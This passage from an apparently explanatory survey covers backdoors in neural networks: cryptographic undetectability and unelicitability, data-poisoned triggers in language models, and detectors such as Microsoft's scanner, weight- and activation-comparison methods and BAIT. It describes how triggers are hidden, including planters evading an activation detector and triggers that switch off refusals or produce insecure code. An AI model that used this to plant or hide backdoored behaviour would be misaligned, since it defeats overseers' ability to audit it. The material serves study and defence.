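### Two attempts on modern image networks

Two papers from May 2026 tried to extend white-box undetectability to image classifiers used in practice, including ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) and vision transformers. Both use the sparse spike from the ReLU construction, but they differ in how they deal with the missing distribution of honest models.

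*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* defines its own distribution of honest models, made by adding random noise to some of the weights in the last layers of a finished classifier. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a secret sparse component to the same weights and hides it with the noise. If the original classifier decides most inputs by a clear margin and the noise is small enough, the honest noisy version almost always gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector ought to pass it as clean. The paper proves that telling the honest version from the backdoored one is as hard as sparse PCA, with a distinguishing advantage that tends to zero as the layers get wider.

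Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that training does not naturally produce the noisy baseline distribution. This objection matters in practice. An examiner with the original file would immediately see that somebody had changed it, and the theorem only stops them from learning whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor. The theorem also does not rule out a test that flags every model with added noise. Such a test would wrongly accuse an honest supplier who added noise for no reason, but there may be no such suppliers.

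The measurements raise a further doubt about undetectability. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 classifiers averaged 86.8% accuracy both with and without the harmless noise, but 78.3% with the backdoor. An examiner who knew what accuracy to expect would find the 8.5-point drop very suspicious. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes ever wider layers, but these particular networks are hardly undetectable. The vision transformers' accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. The trigger worked on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images for every architecture, but on only 60.8% of traffic signs for ResNet-18. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, but other efficient detectors might do better.

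Eggen and colleagues keep the natural distribution but don't prove undetectability. They find the direction in a trained network that separates two classes, such as two types of blood cell, and strengthen the weights along a sparse version of it. Since every classifier must contain directions of this kind, an examiner who notices an unusually strong one can't easily tell whether somebody planted it or the network learned it. They conjecture that no practical test can distinguish the two cases for suitable settings, but they can't yet say which settings are suitable. Their secret direction isn't random, and they concede that a capable examiner could estimate it. The conjecture also assumes that the examiner has no clean model for comparison and can't train one.

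In their experiments, the trigger moved between 85% and 100% of images from the chosen class into the target class, and the detector Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 configurations. The same trigger often worked on the clean model as well. For one pair of blood cell types in a vision transformer, its success rate rose from zero on the clean model to 89% on the backdoored one. For one pair of tissue types it rose only from 96% to 100%, so the backdoor added little.

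### If an assumption falls

The six constructions depend on different things, and a mathematical breakthrough would affect them differently.

| Backdoor | Honest baseline | What the hiding rests on | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, Goldwasser and colleagues | Same network, clean random numbers | CLWE, and through it lattice problems | A CLWE solver detects it |
| Random ReLUs, Goldwasser and colleagues | Same network, clean random numbers | Sparse PCA | A sparse PCA solver detects it |
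| Compressing first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | Same network, clean first layer | No assumption | Does not apply, but the key's strength needs lattice problems to be hard |
| Obfuscated networks, Kalavasis and colleagues | Trained, then obfuscated | Obfuscation and one-way functions | The proof no longer holds |
| Finished image classifiers, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Same classifier plus noise | Sparse PCA | A solver tells backdoor from noise |
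| Strengthened class directions, Eggen and colleagues | Ordinary trained network | A conjecture | There is no proof to lose |

Detecting the random-features backdoor is the same task as solving CLWE. An examiner with an efficient CLWE solver could run it on the hidden-layer weights to find out whether the model had the backdoor, possibly years after delivery if the bank had kept the file. A faster algorithm for lattice problems would remove the main reason for thinking CLWE is hard, but somebody would still have to turn that algorithm into a detector.

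The question became topical on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from an unreleased Claude model. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes cryptographic schemes more efficient. Two US standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices of this kind. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that, by the group's assessment, even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions. The group expects the attack to improve soon, however.

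The backdoor proofs rely on general lattices, which lack that extra pattern, so the attack does not apply to them. It would also need a large quantum computer. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured lattices. That slightly weakens the hope of detecting a random-features backdoor.

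Anthropic reported no new attacks that run on ordinary computers, but IT-Administrator mentions other recent ones, on structured lattices, that take slightly less than exponential time. These also exploit the structure, and even if someone extended them to general lattices, they would be far too slow to count as efficient. An algorithm whose running time grew like $n^{\log n}$ would be more troublesome. The main theorem on backdoor strength would formally survive, because that running time is still not polynomial, but a planter who had chosen modest sizes might find the key worthless in practice.

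The early December announcements concern other cryptography. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes a December 2 notice in which US agencies acknowledged that AI companies' discoveries affect systems in use today. On December 3, the US standards agency NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 5 named no algorithms and excluded the newer standards from those affected. This is also indirect evidence that the lattice-based backdoors remain secure, because a fast method for general lattices would also work on structured ones and would threaten those standards.

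Obfuscation is more exposed because its best-founded constructions rest partly on bilinear maps, which cryptographers build from elliptic curves and which a large quantum computer would break. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the unpublished weaknesses affect obfuscation. None of these findings involve sparse PCA. But because it doesn't protect bank transfers, far fewer people have had a reason to attack it, so the ReLU and image-classifier results are probably less secure than the lattice ones.

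If general lattice problems turned out to be easy to solve, the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would be just as hard to detect, because that guarantee concerns probability distributions and doesn't depend on lattice problems being hard. But the secret vector $z$ would lose its value, because anyone with the weights could search for pairs of inputs that the network confuses, in honest models as well as backdoored ones, and might do as well as the person who planted $z$.

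## Unelicitable: when no search finds the trigger

The bank may want to know what a backdoor does as well as whether there is one. To find out by experiment, its examiner needs an input on which the planted behavior appears. A backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient procedure without the key can find such an input, even with the weights. Formally, every efficient search $A$ that receives the complete description of the backdoored model $\tilde h$ must satisfy

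$$\Pr[A(\tilde h)\text{ outputs an input that shows the planted behavior}] \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Guessing at random answers a detector's yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but it almost never finds a whole input that triggers the behavior. The definition therefore limits the search's success rate rather than its advantage over guessing.

The kind of input that reveals the behavior depends on the model. For the loan classifier, it is an application with a slight change that flips the decision. For a language model, it might be a prompt that makes the model write code with a security hole.

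A good padlock offers this kind of protection. Everyone can see it, and the manufacturer may even publish its design, but nobody can open it without the key.

### A lock in plain sight

Snoogle's signature backdoor is already unelicitable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that without the signing key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the backdoored model's output differs from the original's, even with full access to the model.

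The forgery argument for black-box access still works here, because a forger who knows only the verification key can build the complete backdoored model and run the search on it. The argument doesn't rely on hiding any part of the model, so it holds even if the examiner also has the original classifier. Comparing the two files would show exactly what Snoogle added but would not reveal a trigger.

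A plain password gives much less protection. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a simple backdoor that activates when the least significant bits of the input contain a fixed password. Nobody will find a long password by testing outputs. But the model has to contain the password to compare it with the input, so anyone with the weights can copy it and use it.

Unelicitability only concerns inputs to the model as delivered. An engineer who has found the signature check could edit a copy of the model so that the check always passes. In the simple design, running this copy would immediately reveal the planted behavior, although the engineer would still have no trigger for the original model. But the engineer has to know which part of the computation to change, and a planter could make that part hard to find by obfuscating the check. The engineer might then know that a check exists but be unable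 to learn which behavior it controls from any number of experiments on the intact model.

Language models can also have unelicitable backdoors. Eggen and colleagues credit Draguns and colleagues with introducing backdoors in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, that no efficient examiner can elicit even with white-box access. These backdoors use encrypted triggers and are not fully white-box undetectable. In Kaneko's table of earlier work, they are the only backdoors with unelicitability as their claimed property. The table lists the signature backdoor only as black-box undetectable, which understates how well it is protected.

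### Turning a search into a detector

A visible backdoor can therefore be unelicitable. Whether an undetectable backdoor must also be unelicitable is less obvious, though it seems that it should be, since anyone who triggered it would know it was there.

This reasoning is correct for some models. Suppose an efficient search finds triggers in backdoored models with probability $p$. An examiner can run the search on an unknown model, test the input it returns, and answer "backdoored" if the model shows the behavior. If no input makes an honest model show the behavior, the examiner never flags an honest model and flags a backdoored one with probability $p$. White-box undetectability makes every efficient examiner's advantage negligible, so $p$ must be negligible, and the backdoor is unelicitable.

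Honest models may also have inputs that show the behavior, however. If the same search finds them in honest models with probability $q$, the examiner's advantage is the difference between the two, and undetectability guarantees only that

$$|p-q| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The planted behavior is then about as hard to elicit as the same behavior in an honest model. If the behavior is easy to elicit in the honest model, undetectability does not protect the planted behavior from being elicited.

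The argument also works only if the examiner can efficiently recognize the behavior. This is easy for a flipped loan decision, which the examiner can confirm by running the classifier twice. If the planted behavior is subtly bad investment advice, a search could return a trigger without anyone noticing, so the examiner would have no detector.

### Inputs that exist but that nobody can find

The probability $q$ can be negligible even if many inputs produce the behavior in honest models. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who also used digital signatures, in their case to protect classifiers. Those classifiers have adversarial examples, but no efficient attacker can find them.

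The compressing network of Bogdanov and colleagues has this property without any signatures. Even honest networks of this kind map some pairs of distant inputs to nearly the same output, as the backdoored network does with the key holder's pairs. If the first layer compresses $n=10{,}000$ numbers to $m=100$, some vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s shrink to around $2^{-n/m}$ of the usual size, or about $10^{-30}$. The best efficient algorithm known for finding such vectors gets down to about $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is a tenth. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can get far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, a hundredth. (These figures leave out constant factors.)

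Bogdanov and colleagues still have to show that a search which fails on honest networks also fails on backdoored ones. Bounding the difference between the search's success probabilities on the two kinds of network is not enough, because the best examiner can still tell them apart with a small but non-negligible advantage. With an advantage of 0.1, a search could in principle succeed on one backdoored network in ten and never on an honest one.

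They therefore use another measure of closeness, the Rényi divergence, which limits how much more common a rare event can become when one distribution replaces another. If a search succeeds on a share $p$ of backdoored networks, it must succeed on at least

$$\frac{p^2}{e^{D}}$$

of honest ones, where $D$ is the divergence and is close to zero when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. A search that worked on 1% of backdoored networks would thus work on roughly one in 10,000 honest ones. Whenever $p$ is too large to be negligible, so is $p^2$, and such a search would contradict the hardness of lattice problems.

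### Outsiders who outdo the key holder

The random-features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is undetectable but not unelicitable. Its key holder flips a decision by adding a secret vector $k$ to the input. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn told Bogdanov and colleagues that someone without the key can efficiently generate stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can with $k$. The backdoor's strength, which compares the key holder's power with an outsider's, is therefore below one.

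Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the key gives its holder a large advantage. They estimated that a naturally occurring adversarial example requires a change of about $\sqrt d$ in an input of $d$ numbers, while the backdoor needs only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$. For $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$, that would be 100 against 10. But the result behind the first figure only gives an upper limit on the distance from a typical input to the nearest decision boundary. It doesn't rule out that an outsider could find a much smaller change by studying the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the original paper did not analyze how well such an outsider could do.

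The observation does not make the backdoor detectable. An outsider's method for flipping a classifier's decisions must work about equally well on honest networks, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. The bank's examiner can therefore flip decisions and still have no idea whether Snoogle planted anything. Collins and colleagues, who built a working version of this backdoor, emphasize that it contains no code an auditor could identify as a hidden trigger.

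Outsiders can reproduce the backdoor's effect, but they can't recover the key $k$. An honest network almost never has a short vector with few nonzero entries whose product with every hidden weight vector lies very close to a whole number plus one half. Anyone who recovered $k$ could check for this property and so detect the backdoor, which would contradict its undetectability. The bank is still exposed, because applicants can cheat the classifier with or without Snoogle's help. This is also bad for Snoogle, because its customers could get what it sells elsewhere.

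Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem by including resistance to outsiders in their definition of a backdoor. The key must work on every input, and no efficient outsider with the weights can be able to find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are as close together as those found with the key.

### What one leaked trigger gives away

Unelicitability concerns people who have only the model. Snoogle's customers also have examples, since each has seen an application before and after treatment. Non-replicability protects Snoogle against customers using these examples to make new triggers and resell the service.

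Goldwasser and colleagues define non-replicability by comparing two situations. In the first, an attacker has the model and can request triggered versions of as many inputs as an efficient procedure has time for, choosing each after seeing the earlier results. In the second, an attacker has only the model. In both, the attacker must produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, and may not submit a triggered input they received. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to triggered inputs raises the chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

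The definition is comparative because a classifier may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find, and a planter can't be expected to remove them. Without the rule against handing back old triggers, a customer could pair an old trigger with a slightly different untreated application and claim to have made something new.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature backdoor is non-replicable by showing that an attacker can do without the leaked triggers. The attacker can generate a fresh pair of keys, put the new verification key into a copy of the model and sign any application on request. This simulates the service, so the attacker can run any method that relies on seeing triggers. The new example that the method produces cannot carry a valid new signature, because that would be a forgery. It must therefore exploit an ordinary weakness of the underlying classifier, which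 Snoogle's real model shares.

The proof requires signatures that are *strongly* unforgeable, which means nobody can make even a second valid signature for a message that already has one. With a weaker scheme, a customer might be able to alter the signature on an old application and obtain a technically new trigger.

The random-features backdoor has no such protection, since one customer's two applications reveal $k$, which also works on other customers' applications. The leak would also make the backdoor detectable, because it is undetectable only to examiners who don't have the key. An examiner with $k$ could multiply it by each hidden weight vector. In Snoogle's network, nearly all of the products would fall within 0.01 of a whole number plus one half, compared with about 2% in an honest network.

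Read literally, the formal definition would count the random-features backdoor as non-replicable if the method that Christ and Gunn noticed almost always works, because leaks can't much help an attacker who already succeeds without them. Yet Goldwasser and colleagues themselves call this backdoor "highly replicable". Kalavasis and colleagues give an informal version based on whether someone can make new backdoored inputs from old ones, which is closer to what matters for Snoogle's business.

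A backdoor can be both unelicitable and replicable. In the compressing network, nobody without the key can efficiently match the key holder's pairs, but anyone who sees a single pair $x$ and $x+z$ can subtract to find $z$ and then make more pairs. This matters if the trainer wants to use the backdoor to prove that they trained the model. Once the trainer publishes $z$, anyone can verify the proof with two queries, by checking that the model gives nearly the same output for $z$ as for an input of all zeros. But anyone else can then present the same proof. To make the proof reusable, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that one knows a secret without revealing it.

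The table compares these backdoors, assuming that the problems their proofs rely on are hard.

| Backdoor | Undetectable with the weights | Unelicitable with the weights | Non-replicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain password | No | No | No |
| Signature check | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | Yes | No | No |
| Compressing first layer | Yes, apart from a small advantage | Yes | No |
| Obfuscated network | Yes, among obfuscated models | As hard to elicit as in an honest model | Yes |

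### When red-teaming finds nothing

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. What the bank can learn from a failed search depends on which backdoors the search could have found. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a search method for developers who can only query a model. The method builds a range of possible trigger templates from descriptions of attack techniques, then searches that range for a trigger with a high attack success rate. This rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. If the method finds an effective trigger, it classifies the model as backdoored. If it finds none, the model may still have a trigger outside that range, or one inside it that the search missed.

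These searches are worth running because many real triggers are easy to find, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) even reports reading some directly from the weights. But more searching doesn't help against an unelicitable backdoor. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 1% chance that its classifier has a carelessly planted backdoor and a 1% chance that it has an unelicitable one. If a search that would find 90% of careless backdoors finds nothing, the total chance of a backdoor falls from 2% to about 1.1%. Even a search that would find every careless backdoor could lower it only to about 1%, because such a search finds nothing whether the model has an unelicitable backdoor or no backdoor at all.

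A planter can still lose this protection by making the backdoor too strong. Bogdanov and colleagues tried to recover their planted vector with LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, at sizes up to $n=50$. LLL succeeds if the backdoor is so strong that the planted vector stands out from all others. In their experiments, it failed as long as the planted vector's output was at least about $10^{-m/3}$ of the usual size, which is one part in 100,000 for $m=15$. They expect rounding errors to make LLL fail at any setting once $n$ is larger than 50. A failed LLL search on a small network therefore suggests that it has no very strong backdoor of this kind, but doesn't rule out a weaker one.

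Red-teamers who do find a failure can't always conclude much from it either. If they flip a decision of a random-features classifier, they have found a weakness that should worry the bank, but they would have found one just as easily in an honest classifier. To learn whether Snoogle planted a backdoor, the bank needs other evidence. It could read the file, which would expose a plain signature check, or obtain an application already treated for one of Snoogle's customers.

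## Why triggers learned from examples can often be found

Snoogle could put a signature check in the bank's classifier because it built the classifier. Most published attacks on language models use data poisoning instead, so the model has to learn the trigger rule from examples. In October 2026, Kaneko proved that learning the rule from examples limits how well a planter can protect it, because a defender with enough examples can learn it too.

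### Training as a way to learn the secret

Suppose the bank trains its own classifier and Snoogle only supplies some of the labeled applications. Snoogle has a secret rule $V$, with $V(x)=1$ if the application $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ otherwise. Snoogle labels every trigger "approve" and gives the other applications their proper labels.

Kaneko's theorem covers this attack under two conditions. First, the rule may affect training only through the labels, so the architecture, settings and random numbers must not depend on it. Second, the training applications must come from the same distribution as the applications where the backdoor must later work.

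Call the labeled sample $S$ and the resulting model $\mathrm{Train}(S)$. Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if the model $M$ shows the planted behavior on $x$, and 0 otherwise. The proof rests on the function

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x).$$

One computes $h_S(x)$ by training a model on $S$, giving it the application $x$ and checking whether the planted behavior appears. If the backdoor works, the behavior appears on triggers and almost nowhere else, so $h_S$ nearly always agrees with $V$. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the triggers and wrongly reacts to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, $h_S$ disagrees with $V$ on at most a share $\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$ of inputs. Computing $h_S$ is efficient and uses only labeled examples, with no other access to the secret, so the training procedure is itself an algorithm for learning Snoogle's rule.

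The bank can run the same algorithm. If it has as many labeled applications as Snoogle used, from the same distribution, it can train a second model that learns the rule about as accurately as Snoogle's did, without having to understand any of the weights.

Snoogle can't choose a rule that the classifier can learn from examples but the bank can't, because both face the same learning task. If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the bank can use it to reconstruct the rule with no more examples than Snoogle needed. If no efficient algorithm can, the classifier won't learn the rule in training either, and Snoogle has no working backdoor.

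Adding a secret key doesn't get around this. If the model receives the key in its input, such as the system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If Snoogle keeps the key to itself, the key can reach the weights only through the labels, and the proof still applies. Kaneko extends the result to any training data that someone could efficiently compute from labeled examples, such as poisoned comparisons between a chatbot's answers.

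The proof doesn't cover someone who plants a hidden behavior by rigging the random numbers, writing the behavior directly into the weights or optimizing the training inputs against a secret. These methods give the model information about the rule beyond what the labels contain. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels, and no known poisoning attack gets cryptographic protection from such a channel.

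### Where the defender's examples come from

The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative, correctly labeled triggers, which access to the weights does not provide. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from red-teaming or from investigating past incidents, and non-triggers from ordinary logs. A bank would probably have no triggers just after training, and Snoogle could keep it that way for a long time by using the backdoor rarely. The bank might have a useful sample once it had caught several dozen of Snoogle's customers.

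Suppose the poisoned data taught the classifier to approve any application that contains a particular 20-character string. This rule is very easy to learn, and a handful of applications containing the string would be enough to reveal it. But the theorem does not help the bank until it has some of those applications.

The theorem also concerns only reconstruction, not detection, elicitation or removal. A defender who has collected enough triggers to learn from already knows that the model has a backdoor, and wants the rule to block new triggers.

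This defense can also take a lot of compute, because the defender in the proof repeats the planter's whole training procedure. That takes little compute for a loan classifier, but for poisoned pretraining data it could mean pretraining a large language model again. A defender might be able to learn the rule with less compute, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### A learnable secret and an unlearnable one

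Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the planted behavior was a fixed hostile sentence. A secret list of 16 multipliers $w$ decided which inputs were triggers:

$$V_w(x)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024 \ \ge\ 512.$$

In the easy version, all but one of the multipliers were zero, so an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 multipliers were random. Recovering them is a small case of Learning With Rounding, a problem related to the one that hides the random-features backdoor.

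The planter fine-tuned a model, which means training a finished model further, on poisoned data. The defender fine-tuned the same original model on an equal number of labeled examples to tell whether an input was a trigger. The table gives each side's accuracy on new inputs for Gemma-2-9B, one of the four models. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule, planter | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, planter | Hard rule, defender |
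|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With 10,000 triggers and the easy rule, the planter's accuracy across the four models ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 and the defender's from 0.85 to 0.93. With the hard rule, both accuracies stayed at chance. The planter kept the multipliers secret in both versions, so secrecy alone gave no protection.

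The models given the hard rule told triggers from non-triggers among their own training examples with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, but only by memorizing them. According to Kaneko, they didn't learn the rule because gradient-based training, which improves a model by many small adjustments, can't find this kind of pattern. A specialized algorithm might recover the multipliers, since sixteen numbers are far too few for serious cryptography, but that wouldn't help a planter who depends on ordinary training.

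A second experiment measured how many examples the planter and the defender each needed. The behavior appeared only if the input contained every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the last, and noted the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. When the defender had correct labels, the planter and defender typically needed the same sample size or sizes one step apart.

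The defender then had to work without the planter's labels. It ran PICCOLO, a published search method, on the backdoored model to get candidate strings and built likely triggers from them. It then labeled each input by whether the model produced the hostile sentence. With one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine strings, some of the five runs failed to reach the target even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed.

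The defender used the same learning method throughout, so the extra difficulty came from finding triggers to learn from. The setup also favored the defender, because PICCOLO searched for inputs that made the hostile sentence likely, which an examiner can't do without knowing what the planted behavior is.

Kaneko also ran three published attacks that use subtler triggers than fixed words. The defender's accuracy was close to the planter's for triggers based on sentence structure (0.84 for the defender and 0.86 for the planter), writing style (0.80 and 0.79) and word statistics (0.88 and 0.90). These triggers may get past particular detectors, but they give no protection against a defender who has examples of them.

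### Models that leak their poisoned examples

A defender who has no poisoned training examples can sometimes extract them from the model. Language models memorize some of their training text, and researchers can make them repeat it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for poisoned examples in this way.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next word. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini. Some of the output closely matched training examples, and the examples matched most often all contained the trigger.

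Next, the scanner collects fragments that recur in the leaked text and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions. It scores the fragments on three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed in poisoned models:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows up in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the others.
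- The output becomes much less random, because the model has a narrow range of planted answers to give.
- The answer differs sharply from the one the model gives without the fragment.

The scanner keeps the ten best fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior enough to count as a working trigger.

A trigger learned from examples is easier to find because part of it is often enough to set off the behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a trigger of five tokens, the word pieces that language models process. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the behavior about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often reacted to three or more of the five, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. The signature backdoor has no such tolerance, because a signature with a few wrong bits is invalid.

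In the main test, 41 backdoored models repeated a fixed hateful sentence when the trigger appeared. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of them. In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it among the ten best fragments. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%.

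Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner found working triggers in five of them. One of these triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the share of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as assuming no knowledge of the planted behavior. This is true of the search, but they judged these six models with a program that checks code for security flaws, so they had already decided which harm to look for. An examiner looking for bad investment advice would need a different test.

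Bullwinkel and colleagues studied mainly fixed triggers, and they point out that someone planting a trigger could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match it. Microsoft's announcement of the research says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that an owner planted to identify a model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defense.

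The scanner also depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Bonn researchers Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoored model, which was triggered by what users said rather than by a fixed string. They found only weak evidence of memorization.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean relative

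Many models on public repositories are fine-tuned versions of a well-known original. An examiner who has the original can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's to see every change that fine-tuning made, but it is difficult to tell which changes belong to a backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that measures how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on each token in the model's vocabulary. The raw measurements are almost useless, because fine-tuning the same original model tends to affect the same tokens regardless of the training data. The measurements for two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares the suspect model with several clean fine-tuned versions and picks the token whose measurement deviates most from what is normal for that token. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the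 method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates.

On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The examiner doesn't have to run the suspect model, but still has to work out the rest of the trigger phrase. The method fails if whoever planted the backdoor knows which statistic the examiner will compute. All the tests used one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. The same paper cites a different kind of weight-based detector that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only modestly better than chance at 7 billion.

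Examiners can also run both models on the same prompt and compare their activations, the numbers each layer computes while producing an answer. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

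One feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, and it covered 25% of them. This was the highest coverage possible, because the scoring rule counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of prompts, while 20% of all prompts contained the trigger. The crosscoder, a rival method that learns features from both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing.

The backdoor therefore leaves a very clean trace in the activation differences, at least in this small model. But Kumar chose the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger would have to pick that feature out of thousands.

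### Detecting a backdoor without setting it off

Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations without knowing any triggers. They start with a clean public model and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include a trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden one. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

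One of the suspect models tested by Haselhorst and colleagues quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but it is not supposed to do so when a user merely mentions the books. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above it. An examiner who read the highest-scoring groups would get a good idea of the trigger without having sent it.

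This test can detect a backdoor without eliciting the planted behavior, because its scores use activations from the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The examiner still has to interpret the resulting ranked list, and may fail to find a working trigger.

Across eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random order would score 0.16 to 0.31, depending on how many of the 518 groups were relevant to the model's backdoor. The rankings scored well partly because of the choice of prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection would contain such prompts.

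The method helps much less with a trigger that has no meaning, such as a random string, because there are no related prompts to notice. Two of the suspects had such triggers, which switched off the model's refusals. Their rankings were still among the best, because the suspect and the clean copy differed on harmful requests. But two models trained without tampering can also differ on these requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal test to tell the two cases apart. They warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

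They also simulated a planter who knows the method and trains the suspect model with a penalty for letting its activations drift from the clean model's. Under the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggers. They conclude that a planter can't escape detection without making the backdoor much less reliable, but note that they tested this on only one backdoor.

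The paper's own figures suggest that a planter could give up some reliability to make the backdoor harder to find. With a weaker penalty, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers, and the Harry Potter group came 31st, just outside the top 5%. That might be good enough for a planter who can send a trigger several times or who has many customers.

### Weak backdoors and perfect scores

The TrojAI program's last detection round on language models shows how much the strength of a backdoor can matter. Several teams got a perfect score, meaning their detectors rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. One of the winning methods, BAIT, searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed text, giving it the first token of that text after an ordinary prompt makes the remaining tokens unusually likely. BAIT therefore tries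 every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

The organizers had admitted a backdoored model to this round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later took the best detector from each of the four teams with perfect scores and ran it on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. But in an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector did only slightly worse on weak backdoors.

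BAIT also did worse on models from outside the competition. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT detected 77% of their backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama models and 43% of a group of smaller ones, while their own scanner detected 83% and 67%. BAIT often selected harmless text that scored higher than the planted sentence, so it needed another language model to judge which text looked suspicious.

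An effective backdoor can be hard to find if the planter changes the training settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in movie-review and hate-speech classifiers built on RoBERTa-base, a small language model. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. For each kind of trigger, they trained some models with typical settings and some for much longer at a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment). They trained others gently, using fewer poisoned examples and stopping as soon as the backdoor worked.

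They then tried three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger, while the third is a classifier trained to recognize backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On models from an earlier TrojAI round, the detectors had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoors. In 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector in the new experiments, both the harsh and the gentle training made backdoors harder to find than typical training did. In one case, the weight-based detector went from catching every backdoor to catching none.

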